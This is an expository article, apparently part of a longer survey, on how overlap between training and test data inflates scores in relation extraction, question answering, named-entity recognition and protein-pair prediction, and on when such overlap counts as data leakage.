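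### Large language models

Large language models can do relation extraction from a few examples in the prompt, without training on DocRED, so any facts they recall come from elsewhere. Meng and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo three example documents, and its F1 on Re-DocRED was 32.4% with the original names and 23.1% with new names, a relative drop of 29%. The trained systems had about the same relative drop. GPT-3.5 Turbo's F1 fell from 16.0% to 13.0%. Adding a renamed copy of each example and an instruction to rely on the context raised GPT-4 Turbo's scores to 34.3% and 25.1%, but left the gap almost unchanged.

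Both models are now old, and tests of newer ones have mostly used question answering. For *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,200 questions about 100 Wikipedia introductions and replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones, keeping the structure of each text. All nine models did worse on the invented versions, by 1.3 to 5.3 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of them, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, which nearly doubled its error rate.

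Tighidet and colleagues also checked whether the wrong answers were the true answers to the original questions, which would suggest that a model had ignored the text and recalled the fact. On questions that required reasoning, only 1.0% to 3.2% of the errors were. Some other effect of unfamiliar names must account for most of the drop. The same may be true of the DocRED renaming tests, where the systems mainly missed relations. But a text with only invented names also contains little to prompt recall of the original fact. As Tighidet and colleagues replaced more of the entities, accuracy fell until about half were new and then partly recovered, which suggests that familiar names interfere when the facts around them have changed.

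The effect is larger when a passage directly contradicts what the model learned in training. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) collected questions that a model answered consistently, then gave it passages that supported or contradicted its answer. Some contradictions were absurd, such as the claim that a dance party had made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. The contradictions had little effect when models only had to copy the relevant sentence. When models had to answer from the passage alone, all of them did worse on contradictory passages, and GPT-5.2 was about 31 points less accurate on the absurd ones than on passages that supported its answer. Relation extraction from documents is probably closer to the second task, since many facts have to be inferred from several sentences.

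Other research on language models has mixed results. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, found that models often used only their stored knowledge in multi-step problems that required combining it with new information. *Conflicts in Texts*, a 2025 survey, describes studies that reached opposite conclusions about whether models favour stored knowledge or the text. In one of these studies, models accepted a coherent passage when it was the only evidence, but preferred their own answer when they saw evidence on both sides.

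Models can also follow the text when they should ignore it. Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge and treat the passage as a distraction. Its accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge and 33.7% when the passage gave plausible support for a different answer.

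## Repeated questions, answers and names in other language tasks

Ign F1 corrects for seen facts within a single score, and the gap between that score and F1 is hard to interpret. Researchers in question answering and name recognition have mostly used a simpler method, splitting the test items into seen and unseen and reporting a score for each group, as Taillé and colleagues did for relations. Readers can then see how much of a model's success comes from seen items, although seen and unseen items may also differ in difficulty.

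### Two kinds of overlap in question answering

In open-domain question answering, a system answers short factual questions and has to find or remember the facts itself. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) examines three popular datasets. Natural Questions has 79,168 training questions and 3,610 test questions, all real Google searches. TriviaQA has 78,785 training questions and 11,313 test questions, taken from trivia websites. WebQuestions has 3,778 training questions and 2,032 test questions, which its creators collected from Google's search suggestions. All three have random splits, and none contains exact duplicate questions.

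Lewis and colleagues measured overlap in two ways. A test question has answer overlap if some training question has the same answer, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. It has question overlap if some training question is a paraphrase of it and has the same answer.

| Share of test questions with | WebQuestions | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer that recurs in training | 57.9% | 63.6% | 71.7% |
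| A paraphrase in training | 27.5% | 32.5% | 33.6% |

Answer overlap alone is weak evidence of shared facts. For example, "8" is one of the shared answers in Natural Questions, but two questions with that answer may have nothing else in common. Measured overlap also depends on how many answers a dataset accepts per question, because one shared answer is enough for a match. TriviaQA lists 13.7 acceptable answers per question on average, compared with 1.2 for Natural Questions. DocRED's matching rule is similarly biased towards entities with many names.

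A program can compare answers, but it would miss many paraphrased questions and accept some false matches, so Lewis and colleagues had people look for repeated questions. They randomly sampled 1,000 test questions from each dataset. For each one, a program listed up to 50 training questions whose answer matched the test answer, contained it or formed part of it. Three expert annotators then looked in the list for a paraphrase of the test question. A test question with an empty list counted as new. On a sample of 100 questions, two annotators agreed 93% of the time.

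In a check of 100 pairs of repeated questions, 81 differed by only one or two words, such as "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie". Another 14 required some skill at recognising paraphrases, and 5 required more. The annotators sometimes counted questions with different meanings as repeats. In WebQuestions, they matched a question about the last time the Mets won the World Series with one about when the Mets won the pennant, which is a different title.

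### Scores on repeated and new questions

Lewis and colleagues used these labels to divide each test set into questions with question overlap, questions with answer overlap only, and questions with no overlap. A system can answer the first kind by remembering a training question. For the second, it needs to choose the right answer from those in the training set, and for the third, it needs an answer that no training question had.

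They obtained the predictions of several published systems and sorted them by subset. Three of the systems, FiD, RAG and DPR, retrieve Wikipedia text and answer from it. BART and the much larger T5-11B are closed-book models, which answer from memory after training on question-answer pairs. Lewis and colleagues added two lookups that find the most similar training question and return its answer. One compares questions by their numerical representations (the "dense" lookup) and the other by the words they share. These are the percentages of Natural Questions answers that exactly matched a reference answer:

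| System | All questions | Repeated question | Repeated answer only | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| RAG | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| DPR | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Dense lookup | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Shared-word lookup | 22.2 | 56.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 |

BART scored 26.5% overall but got almost no questions right when the answer was absent from the training set. The dense lookup matched BART on Natural Questions and beat it on TriviaQA, 28.9% to 26.7%, while BART was one point ahead on WebQuestions. Weighting the three subset scores by subset size suggests that repeated questions accounted for about 86% of BART's correct answers and 46% of FiD's.

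Six of the seven systems scored between 68% and 77% on the repeated questions. These scores hardly distinguish the systems, since only about 325 of the 1,000 annotated questions were repeats and each score has a margin of error of about five points. On questions with no overlap, the same six systems scored between 0% and 34.5%. T5-11B did better than any of the retrieval systems on repeats, but it correctly answered only about half as many no-overlap questions as DPR, the weakest retrieval system.

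Systems score low on no-overlap questions partly because these questions are harder. Lewis and colleagues warn that frequent answers, such as countries, whole numbers and public figures, will be rarer in this subset, so a system that is good only at common answers will score worse on it. The answers can also be hard to match. For example, a system that answered "about 1,050 kg" would get no credit when the listed answer is "1,020 – 1,080 kg". FiD's fall from 51.4% to 34.5% therefore reflects both the loss of repeated material and the harder questions. The lookups' scores are easier to interpret because the lookups can only repeat training answers.

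### New entities and new combinations

Liu, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering*, divided the new questions more finely. They broke each question into its question word, verb, named entities and remaining phrases. A test question is a new combination if all its pieces occur in training but never together in one question. For example, "when is the next scandal episode coming out" is a new combination if the training set has the same question about another show and other questions about *Scandal*. A new-entity question names an entity that no training question names. Four expert annotators checked the sorting, which covered 2,539 of the 3,610 Natural Questions test items.

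FiD scored 78.9% on overlapping questions, 47.7% on new entities and 40.0% on new combinations. T5-11B, a closed-book model, scored 81.5%, 12.6% and 17.5%. A closed-book model has little information about an unfamiliar entity, while FiD can look it up. More than half of T5-11B's answers to new questions also occur in the training data. When Liu and colleagues replaced new entities in the questions and passages with familiar ones, the scores of the retrieval systems hardly changed, so the names themselves were probably not the main obstacle.

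Part of the remaining gap comes from the search for relevant passages. DPR's search component, which FiD also uses, ranked a passage with the answer among its first 20 results for 89.5% of overlapping questions and about 75% of the others. Accuracy also correlated with how often a question's general pattern occurred in training.

Whether an entity counts as new depends on the size of the training set. WebQuestions has so few training questions that many well-known entities count as new, and Liu and colleagues note that questions about them would mostly count as new combinations in a larger dataset.

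### What later datasets and models changed

The systems in both studies are old, and their training questions were a much better guide to what they had been trained on than a training split is for a current language model. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, sorted the same kind of test items by whether a model's pre-training text contained the answer. They could do this because the nanochat models were trained on a public collection of 97 million web documents. For each of 3,610 Natural Questions items, a search engine fetched 100 documents, a program looked for the answer in them, and a language model judged whether the surrounding text answered the question. The answer appeared in the fetched documents for 73.9% of the questions, and 66.2% also passed the language model's check. One that failed was the question of whom Justin Bieber's "Love Yourself" is about. The dataset's answer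 is Rihanna, but the page the search found mentions her only in a remark about Icelandic musicians.

A nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters correctly answered 19.6% of the supported questions from memory and 0.8% of the unsupported ones. Its accuracy on supported questions was more than twice as high when the answer appeared in more than 50 documents as when it appeared in one to five. The model also did better on supported questions when it was given the relevant passage. On SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, it scored 67.2% on supported questions and 55.4% on unsupported ones. That gap shrank from about 12 points to 5 when the answers were scored by a language model rather than by exact match. Supported questions may also be easier in other ways, since they concern things that people write about more.

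Grouping questions by the contents of the benchmark's own training split would miss most of this knowledge. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, found the same problem in search agents, language models that learn to look things up before answering. For 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions, the encyclopedia the agents searched lacked the documents with the evidence. One agent still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once during training, and 831 correctly on every attempt. Zhao and colleagues attribute the correct answers largely to the model's memory, though some may be lucky guesses.

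Researchers still use Natural Questions to train and test search agents. *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (2026) uses the same set-up as Search-R1, an influential earlier agent, and others. It trains on 169,615 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and tests on 51,713 questions from seven datasets, including the Natural Questions test split. *CO-GRAFT* (2026) trains on the same two datasets and tests on 1,000 random questions from each. About a third of its Natural Questions test questions probably have a near-copy in the training set, as in 2020.

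The effect of repeated questions depends on which score is reported. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) reports a single average over all the questions in the seven datasets. With test sets of the usual sizes, Natural Questions supplies 7% of those questions, and its repeated questions make up a little over 2%. These repeats can barely move the average, although they could raise the separate Natural Questions score by several points. *ReSeek* (2025) uses the same training data but adds a test set about an invented world, whose facts a model can't have learned in earlier training.

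Some dataset builders now check for overlap themselves. *CCQA* (2021), a collection of about 55 million distinct question-answer pairs from the web, shares fewer eight-word sequences with the standard test sets than those benchmarks' own training splits do. This suggests less copying, but a search for eight-word sequences can miss paraphrases. For example, the two questions about *A Goofy Movie* have eight words each and share a run of only six, so the search would not match them.

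*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) compared passages by searching its Natural Questions training data, after removing exact matches, for sentences of at least eight words that also occur in other benchmarks. It found none in two datasets built from recent or invented text. In MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that require several passages, 26.6% of the passages contained such a sentence, and 97.8% of the questions had at least one such passage. Because one match is enough to count a question, the larger number gives little idea of how many answers a model could have remembered.

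### Names that recur in training

Name recognition means finding names in a text and labelling each as a person, place, organisation or another type. *Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition* (Augenstein, Derczynski and Bontcheva, 2017) compared three systems on newswire, broadcasts, web pages, phone calls and tweets. The share of test names absent from training ranged from 35% in one newswire collection to 93% in a small set of tweets. Average F1 was 22 to 36 points lower on unseen names than on seen ones, mainly because the systems missed more unseen names.

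However, names that occurred in training are not always easier. The exception in Augenstein and colleagues' results was a collection of Usenet posts, where the systems averaged about 1% F1 on both seen and unseen names. Most of the seen names in those posts had usually been labelled differently in training. *Rethinking Generalization of Neural Models* (2020) reports a similar effect in CoNLL, a standard newswire dataset, where names with a different label in training were harder than names that did not occur in training.

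The measured overlap in names can also vary widely depending on what is counted. Leaman, Islamaj and Lu (2026), in *What Do Biomedical NER and Entity Linking Benchmarks Measure?*, measured it in nine biomedical datasets at four levels: all words, words inside names, whole names, and the database identifiers of the named concepts. In CellLink, which covers types of cells, the overlap was 27.9% for words inside names, 9.1% for whole names and 40.6% for identifiers. The names are often new arrangements of familiar words, such as "resting CD4 memory T cells", for concepts that the training set also covers. Comparing only whole names would therefore make CellLink's test set look mostly new.

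These percentages are Jaccard overlaps, which divide the number of shared items by the number of distinct items in either set. They are usually much lower than the share of test items that a model has seen in training. If a training set has 1,000 distinct names, a test set has 200, and 100 are in both, the Jaccard overlap is 100/1,100, or about 9%, but the model has seen half of the test names.

### Contaminated and clean names

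Babl, Hennen and colleagues (2025), in *Random Splitting Negatively Impacts NER Evaluation*, give the fullest treatment of the problem for named entity recognition. They call a test name contaminated if the training set contains the same words with the same capitalization and type, and clean otherwise. A name that had a different type in training therefore counts as clean, although it may be harder than a name that is absent from training.

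They examined seven datasets and found overlap in all of them. In five of these they trained three systems: DiffusionNER, ASP and ITER, which take quite different approaches to finding names. Their measure of inflation replaces recall with clean recall, the share of clean test names that the model finds:

F1(clean) = 2 × precision × clean recall / (precision + clean recall)

ΔF1 = F1 − F1(clean)

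Precision still includes the contaminated names, whereas Ign F1 corrects precision and leaves recall unchanged. In the earlier example of 90 predictions, precision was 60/90 and recall on unseen facts was 33/70, so F1(clean) is 0.552 and ΔF1 is 0.079. F1(clean) is therefore close to the Ign F1 of 0.559 and well above the unseen-only F1 of 0.496.

Babl and colleagues also considered correcting precision. In their example, a model labels Alice, Bob and Charlie as people in the sentence "Alice and Bob meet at Checkpoint Charlie", where Alice is contaminated and Charlie is a mistake. Ordinary precision is 2/3, which falls to 1/2 when Alice is excluded. They kept ordinary precision partly for simplicity, since researchers only have to rerun the test with the contaminated names removed from the answer key.

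Leaving precision unchanged has another advantage, which the paper doesn't discuss. If a model finds seen and unseen names equally often, clean recall equals ordinary recall and ΔF1 is zero. The gap between F1 and Ign F1 usually isn't zero in that case, so ΔF1 is a more reliable sign that a model does better on seen names, though memory may not be the reason. However, ΔF1 can't detect whether a model makes more false predictions around unfamiliar names.

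ΔF1 also understates the loss of recall. If precision is fixed and close to recall, a small fall in recall lowers F1 by about half as much. On ACE05, for example, ASP's recall fell from 90.5% to 78.6% on clean names, a drop of 11.9 points, while ΔF1 was 6.3 points.

The table shows the results after training on the original splits. The second column is the share of test samples that contain at least one contaminated name. ASP failed to train properly on GENIA, a biomedical dataset.

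| Dataset | Contaminated samples | ITER F1 | ITER F1(clean) | ΔF1, ITER | ΔF1, ASP | ΔF1, DiffusionNER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciERC | 50% | 69.24 | 67.36 | 1.88 | 1.75 | 1.62 |
| ACE05 | 70% | 89.53 | 82.69 | 6.84 | 6.34 | 8.85 |
| GENIA | 74% | 80.82 | 77.15 | 3.67 | – | 3.19 |
| CoNLL04 | 83% | 91.23 | 89.21 | 2.02 | 3.19 | 2.27 |
| NYT | 99% | 94.48 | 82.12 | 12.36 | 14.91 | 7.68 |

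On NYT, the three systems have nearly the same F1, from 94.4 to 95.0, but their F1(clean) scores differ by almost eight points, from 79.5 for ASP to 87.4 for DiffusionNER. The published F1 is therefore almost no help in choosing between them for text full of new names. However, the clean names in NYT may be unusual, since 99% of its test samples contain a name from training.

The contamination rate doesn't predict ΔF1 well across datasets. CoNLL04 has more contaminated samples than ACE05 but much smaller gaps. A sample counts as contaminated whether it has one seen name or ten, and the datasets differ in how much the surrounding text reveals about a name.

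To vary contamination within a dataset, Babl and colleagues built training sets in which the share of samples containing a name from the test set ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They kept the training set size and the test set fixed. They drew five training sets at each of the 11 levels and trained all three systems on each, for 825 models across the five datasets. Contamination correlated at 0.57 with ΔF1, at 0.52 with the score on contaminated names and at only 0.18 with the score on clean names.

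Some of the first correlation is built in, because at 0% contamination the test set has no seen names and ΔF1 must be zero. The contrast between 0.52 and 0.18 is more informative, since it suggests that seeing test names in training helps a model mostly with those names. Contaminated samples also tend to contain more names, which gives a model more examples to learn from and might account for the small gain on clean ones.

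### Cutting a dataset into separate parts

Babl and colleagues also offer a way to avoid the overlap when someone first divides a dataset. It treats the dataset as a network of documents linked by shared names:

1. Make each document a point in the network.
2. Link two documents if they share a name, and give the link a weight equal to the number of names they share.
3. Set the desired sizes of the training, development and test sets.
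4. Use METIS, a standard program for dividing networks, to split the points into three groups of about those sizes, with as little total weight as possible on the links between groups.

Suppose two of six articles have to go in the test set. Articles 1 and 2 both mention Stockholm and Sweden, and article 3 mentions Sweden. Articles 4 and 5 mention Ulm, and article 6 mentions only Edwin Hubble. A random split that tests on articles 2 and 4 cuts links with a total weight of 4, because articles 1 and 2 share two names, articles 2 and 3 share one, and articles 4 and 5 share one. Testing on articles 4 and 5 instead cuts no links, so the training and test sets share no names.

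If article 5 also mentions Sweden, it joins the two groups and no such split exists. The best test set is then articles 4 and 6, which leaves one name, Ulm, in both the training and test sets. Zero overlap requires keeping every chain of documents connected by shared names on one side of the split. A name as common as Sweden would connect hundreds of documents, which would usually end up in the training set because it is the largest.

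The method removed all contamination from ACE05, ADE, GENIA and SciERC, and greatly reduced it in the other three datasets. It also kept every document, whereas deleting the contaminated samples from the training set would have removed most of the data in some datasets. Babl and colleagues faced this loss of data in their controlled experiment, where the number of available clean or contaminated samples limited the size of every training set.

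Splitting the documents this way makes the test set less representative. METIS doesn't consider which types of name each part contains, and in ACE05 and GENIA it left some types with fewer than 20 examples. Babl and colleagues fixed this by changing the proportions to 80% training, 10% development and 10% test. Common names also link documents together, so a test set without overlap will tend to contain rarer names and documents that mention few names or none. Lewis and colleagues warned about the same bias in their no-overlap questions, and the real text on which people use name recognition contains plenty of common names.

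Earlier results also can't be compared with results on a new split, so every system needs retraining. Babl and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend reporting ΔF1 on the old splits as well. They did not train any systems on the new splits, so it is unclear how far scores would fall, or whether they would fall by about as much as F1(clean) suggests.

### Splitting again or leaving items out

Leaving seen items out of the score takes much less work than splitting the data again, because it needs no new training. It also works on old predictions, which let Lewis and colleagues analyse systems that other people had built. But it shrinks the test set and changes its composition. *FlexiSLM* (2026), a study of a model that answers spoken questions, found that 60 of the 300 questions in one test set appeared word for word in the model's training data, and recalculated the scores without them.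 The repeated questions were mostly about common knowledge, such as capitals and authors, so removing them would make the test harder even for a model that had not been trained on any of the questions.

The same uncertainty affects newer language models. For each of 12 models, *From Small to Large* (2026) separated the medical exam questions whose text the model could reconstruct from those it could not. Accuracy was higher on the questions the model could reconstruct, by 7.4 points with answer choices and 14.5 points without them. These questions might also be easier, because widely discussed medical facts are more likely to appear both in exams and elsewhere in the training text.

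*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) directly compares the two remedies on a small task, sorting product names into categories for price statistics. A generator produced the names from a limited set of parts, so 34.1% of the test names also occur in training. The study scored four simple models on the full test set, on unseen names only, and after deleting all duplicates and splitting the data again. The table gives F1 in percent.

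| Model compares | Full test set | Unseen names only | Duplicates removed, new split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short runs of letters | 99.72 | 99.63 | 99.70 |
| Words and pairs of words | 96.71 | 95.80 | 96.34 |
| Single words | 96.61 | 95.68 | 96.16 |
| Runs of one to three words | 96.47 | 95.48 | 96.25 |

The three word-based models lost about one point when the seen names were left out, but less than half as much with the new split, probably because the two procedures remove different names. A name that the generator produces often will usually be in both the training and the test set, so ignoring seen names removes it from the test. Deleting duplicates keeps one copy, which can still land in the test set. The new test set therefore contains common names that were not in the training set, while the unseen-only test consists mostly of rare names.

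If this explanation is right, testing on rarer names caused about half of the drop in the unseen-only score, and the repeats inflated the original score by roughly half a point or less. The two weakest models also swapped ranks after the new split, but they were within 0.2 points of each other on every test, and the study treats the three word-based models as interchangeable. The proportions may be quite different for questions or facts, because this task is easy and its repeats are exact.

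Babl and colleagues suggest applying their method to relation extraction, but expect it to be expensive and complex. For DocRED, the links would represent shared facts, which are much rarer than shared names. At least 87% of the facts in its human-labelled documents occur in only one document. The rest recur often enough that an average document contains one to three of them, so chains of shared facts would probably connect a large part of the dataset, and a cut could reduce the overlap without removing it. The cut would also have little effect on the overlap for the highest-scoring systems, because they also train on the distantly supervised documents, which contain many of the same facts however the human-labelled ones are divided.

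## When shared facts count as leakage

Whether a score should exclude shared facts depends on what the score is for, because the texts people run a relation extractor on will also contain facts from its training data. Researchers call overlap data leakage when it makes a score misleading, and whether it does depends on the claim the score is used to support.

### Definitions of data leakage

Kaufman and colleagues (2012), in *Leakage in data mining*, define leakage as introducing "information about the data mining target that should not be legitimately available". The target is whatever the model has to predict. One of their examples is a 2011 contest to predict links in a social network, which a team won by identifying the anonymous users. To prevent leakage, they recommend managing the data so that a model learns only from information it could legitimately have when it makes a prediction.

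By this definition, recalling a fact from the training set is not obviously leakage. The labels in DocRED's training documents are meant to be learned from, and the facts a model memorises from them are available to anyone who uses it.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, tie the definition to the claim that a researcher makes. For them, leakage is a relationship between a model's inputs and the right answers that exists only because of how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. The cases that the claim is about lack this relationship, so the test score is usually too high. They list eight types in three groups:

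| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data not separate | No test set | Testing a model on its own training data |
| | Joint pre-processing | Copying rare examples before splitting the data, so that copies land on both sides |
| | Joint feature selection | Choosing the inputs that best predict the answers in the whole dataset |
| | Duplicates | The same record in both training and test sets |
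| Illegitimate inputs | No subtypes | Predicting high blood pressure from whether a patient takes drugs for it |
| Test data unlike the cases of interest | Temporal leakage | Forecasting events with a model trained on later data |
| | Dependent training and test data | Tissue images from the same patients on both sides, when the claim is about new patients |
| | Sampling bias | Leaving borderline cases out of a test of autism diagnosis |

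They found 22 papers reporting such errors in 17 scientific fields, with 294 affected studies. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 41 papers, 30 fields and 648 affected studies. A single review of legal research accounted for 156 of those studies, so the total depends heavily on which fields have checked their own work. Most reviews covered only the published papers, not the code, and in *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest the true number is much larger.

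The list covers studies that use a model's performance to support a scientific claim. It leaves out research on machine-learning methods, which includes most work on DocRED, but its categories still apply. Fact overlap fits best under dependence between training and test data. It would count as duplication only if the same documents appeared in both sets.

Kapoor and Narayanan don't count dependence between training and test data as leakage if the cases that a claim is about depend on the training data in the same way. This exception matters for DocRED, whose documents were randomly selected from one pool of Wikipedia introductions. If about 8% of the facts in its test documents also occur in the human-labelled training documents, the same should be true of another thousand introductions from that pool. The ordinary F1 is therefore a fair estimate of how a model would score on those introductions.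 The overlap is leakage only if someone claims that the model would do as well on facts that aren't in its training data.

### Overlap, leakage, contamination and memorisation

Fact overlap is a property of two datasets, whether or not anyone trains a model on them. For example, a training set and a test set overlap if each contains an article that supports (Stockholm, country, Sweden). Leakage can happen without overlap. In the blood pressure example, a model could infer the answer from the drug records even if every test patient were new.

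Contamination means that a language model's training data includes the benchmark's own items or close copies of them. For example, the spoken-question model in *FlexiSLM* had trained on 60 of the 300 questions in one test.

Memorisation is a property of a trained model. A model could memorise a fact about the harpist who joined the Kungliga Hovkapellet in the 1850s, and if no test document mentioned the harpist, no score would change. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a formal definition for a training example and its label:

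memorisation = P(correct label after training with the example) − P(correct label after training without it)

Feldman suggests calling a label memorised when this difference exceeds a fixed number, such as 0.5. Suppose a model trained on (Riddarhuset, country, Sweden) gets the triple right in 95% of training runs, and a model trained on the same data without that triple gets it right in 80%, because the name looks Swedish. The difference is 0.15, so by this standard the model has not memorised the fact, even though the fact was in its training data and its answer is correct.

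### The argument for ignoring seen facts

Yao and colleagues justify Ign F1 in two sentences, which amount to this argument:

1. The score should show how well a model extracts facts from new text.
2. A model can get a seen fact right without reading the text.
3. A correct answer on a seen fact is therefore weak evidence that the model can extract facts.

Suppose one model reads well and finds 80% of all facts, while another only recalls its training data and finds 80% of the seen facts and 4% of the unseen ones. The first model is 20 times as likely as the second to be correct on an unseen fact. On a seen fact, they are equally likely to be correct, so a correct answer doesn't help tell them apart. Similarly, on CoNLL04, the rule that never looked at the sentence did about as well on exact matches as the trained systems.

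### Objection: new text contains old facts

People who apply a relation extractor to new text don't need every fact in it to be new. Newspapers and encyclopedias repeatedly mention that Stockholm is in Sweden, and Yao and colleagues call the overlap between training and test facts inevitable. An estimate of how many facts a system will find in the next thousand articles should include the common ones.

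This is a good reason to keep reporting the ordinary F1, but only if the user's documents resemble the test set. Hospital records or company reports will share a different proportion of facts with the training data. The model in the earlier example finds 90% of the seen facts and 47% of the unseen ones, so its overall recall is 60% when 30% of the facts are seen, 49% when 5% are seen, and 73% when 60% are seen. A user who has both recall figures can work out the right average for their own documents, which they can't do from F1 and Ign F1 alone.

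The purpose of relation extraction also weakens the objection. Yao and colleagues present the task as a way to build large knowledge graphs. Finding facts that were already used in training does little to expand such a graph, although a repeated statement can help confirm an existing entry.

### Objection: a model that can recall may still read

A model may be able to recall a fact that appeared in training, but a correct prediction of that fact doesn't show that it did. A model that reads the text well will also get most seen facts right, so ignoring them discards some correct predictions that didn't depend on recall.

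The argument holds despite this objection because it requires only that a correct answer on a seen fact could have come from either reading or recall. There is also direct evidence that some models recall facts. When Taillé and colleagues swapped killer and victim in test sentences, two of their three systems reported the original killing more often than the one in the sentence.

A bigger problem is that systems can also predict many unseen facts without reading the document, so the same reasoning would exclude those too. The DocRED systems that Chen and colleagues tested kept most of their F1 when given only the two entity names, far more than facts repeated from the human-labelled documents could explain. Excluding seen facts makes the score better evidence of reading, but a system can still score high on the remaining facts through pre-training or by guessing from the names.

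It isn't always clear which knowledge a model should be allowed to use. DocRED's rules excluded outside knowledge, but Yao and colleagues classified 16.6% of a sample of the labelled relations as needing common sense. For example, one article says King Henry I of France gave Adelaide to William Busac in marriage and that the couple had four children, and a reader has to infer that they were spouses.

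It seems fair for a model to know what marriage is, but not to know in advance that William married Adelaide. Knowing that Stockholm is in Sweden is somewhere in between, because a reader can combine it with an article that places Riddarhuset in Stockholm to infer that Riddarhuset is in Sweden. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that models can similarly benefit from combining rare things they have memorised. Ign F1 doesn't penalise this kind of recall, since it counts the Riddarhuset triple as unseen even if the model memorised the Stockholm one.

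### Objection: seen facts are easier

Facts that appear in both training and test documents tend to be common ones about well-known places and people. Removing them makes the test harder, so a model's score can fall even if it memorised nothing. The no-overlap questions of Lewis and colleagues had the same problem because their answers were rarer.

Researchers can avoid this problem by changing the training data instead of the test. They delete the matching training examples, retrain the model and score it on the same test items, so the test's difficulty stays the same. This takes much more computation than recalculating a score, and the smaller training set may make the model slightly worse for other reasons. The method has still become common in biology, and one of the drug-binding studies described below makes it possible to estimate how much of a drop in score comes from difficulty.

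### Feldman's case for memorisation

Feldman's paper explains why accurate models may need to memorise even examples that look like noise. Photographs of birds, for instance, fall into many subgroups by species, angle and background. A few subgroups are common and many are rare, a pattern called a long-tailed distribution.

In a training set of n photographs, many subgroups will appear exactly once. Some of these turn up about once in every n photographs, so memorising the label of the single example will help with later photographs of the same kind. Others are so rare that memorising the example is pointless. One example isn't enough for a learning algorithm to distinguish these cases, so it has to memorise both to avoid missing the useful ones.

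Feldman turns this into a lower bound on the error. Take all the items that occur exactly once in the training set and count how many of them the model still gets wrong:

expected error ≥ best possible error + τ × (expected number of such items)

Here τ is the expected frequency of an item that occurred once in training. Feldman works out an example with 50,000 training samples drawn from 50,000 possible items, where the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i. There τ is about 0.47/n, so an item that occurred once in training will occur on average about 0.47 times in the next 50,000 samples. About 17% of the training samples are items that occur only once. An algorithm that fails to fit them would have an error about 7 percentage points above the best possible error, which is about 15% with ten classes.

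There is some experimental support for the theory. Models tend to be less accurate when they are trained with methods that protect privacy by limiting what they can memorise about any one example. Feldman cites a model that reached 82.7% accuracy on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, with such protection and 92.8% without it. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) counts its results as support. But the 2025 survey cautions that it is unclear how far the theory extends to more typical datasets, and that memorising hurts when many labels are wrong.

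The theory supports the natural-mix objection more than it supports counting recalled facts as extracted ones. In Feldman's simplest model, items recur unchanged, so memorising an item helps only when that same item comes up again. Memorisation would not raise the score on a test without seen items, and the 7 points would disappear. Feldman then extends the model to subgroups, where memorising one photograph helps with different photographs of the same species. That benefit would remain if seen items were removed. Relational facts are closer to the simple model. A system that has memorised that Riddarhuset is in Sweden can use this whenever the two names appear together, but it hasn't learned much about how to find other facts in a text.

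### Pairs of proteins

Biologists use models to predict which proteins bind to each other. A test pair can be absent from the training data even though both of its proteins occur there in other pairs. Park and Marcotte (2012), in *A flaw in the typical evaluation scheme for pair-input computational predictions*, sort test pairs by whether both, one or neither of their proteins occur in training. They tested seven prediction methods on yeast and human data, and the methods performed significantly differently on the three classes. Such methods generally do much better on pairs that share proteins with the training set.

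| Proteins in the pair that occur in training | Random test sets | All possible human pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both | More than 99% | 19.2% |
| One | Less than 1% together with "neither" | 49.2% |
| Neither | Less than 1% together with "one" | 31.6% |

The last column covers about 241 million possible pairs and assumes that the training data include every protein with a well-established interaction. Judging by its percentages, only about 44% of human proteins have such an interaction. Random test sets look so different from this column because biologists study some proteins far more than others, and a random split puts pairs involving each well-studied protein in both the training and test sets.

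Which score matters depends on the intended use. Park and Marcotte say a random test "may be just fine" for someone interested only in pairs of familiar proteins, as long as that person states this limit. For a general-purpose method, they ask for a separate score for each class. This is more informative than ignoring the familiar pairs, because the reader gets both numbers. According to Princeton University's list, 42 of the 59 studies Park and Marcotte reviewed had the problem.

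Later work casts doubt on random tests even for familiar proteins. A few "hub" proteins have many partners. *Democratizing protein language models with parameter-efficient fine-tuning* explains that a model can learn that a hub usually interacts and then predict an interaction whenever it appears, without learning anything about the other protein.

In *Cracking the black box of deep sequence-based protein–protein interaction prediction*, Bernett, Blumenthal and List (2024) tested six deep-learning methods on seven datasets. They conclude that models tested on random splits learn only from the number of partners each protein has and from similarities between protein sequences. *Towards a more accurate and reliable evaluation of machine learning protein–protein interaction*, a 2025 study, reports that shuffling the interactions did not affect the methods' performance as long as each protein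 kept its number of partners. When the split kept similar proteins on the same side, all the methods did no better than random guessing.

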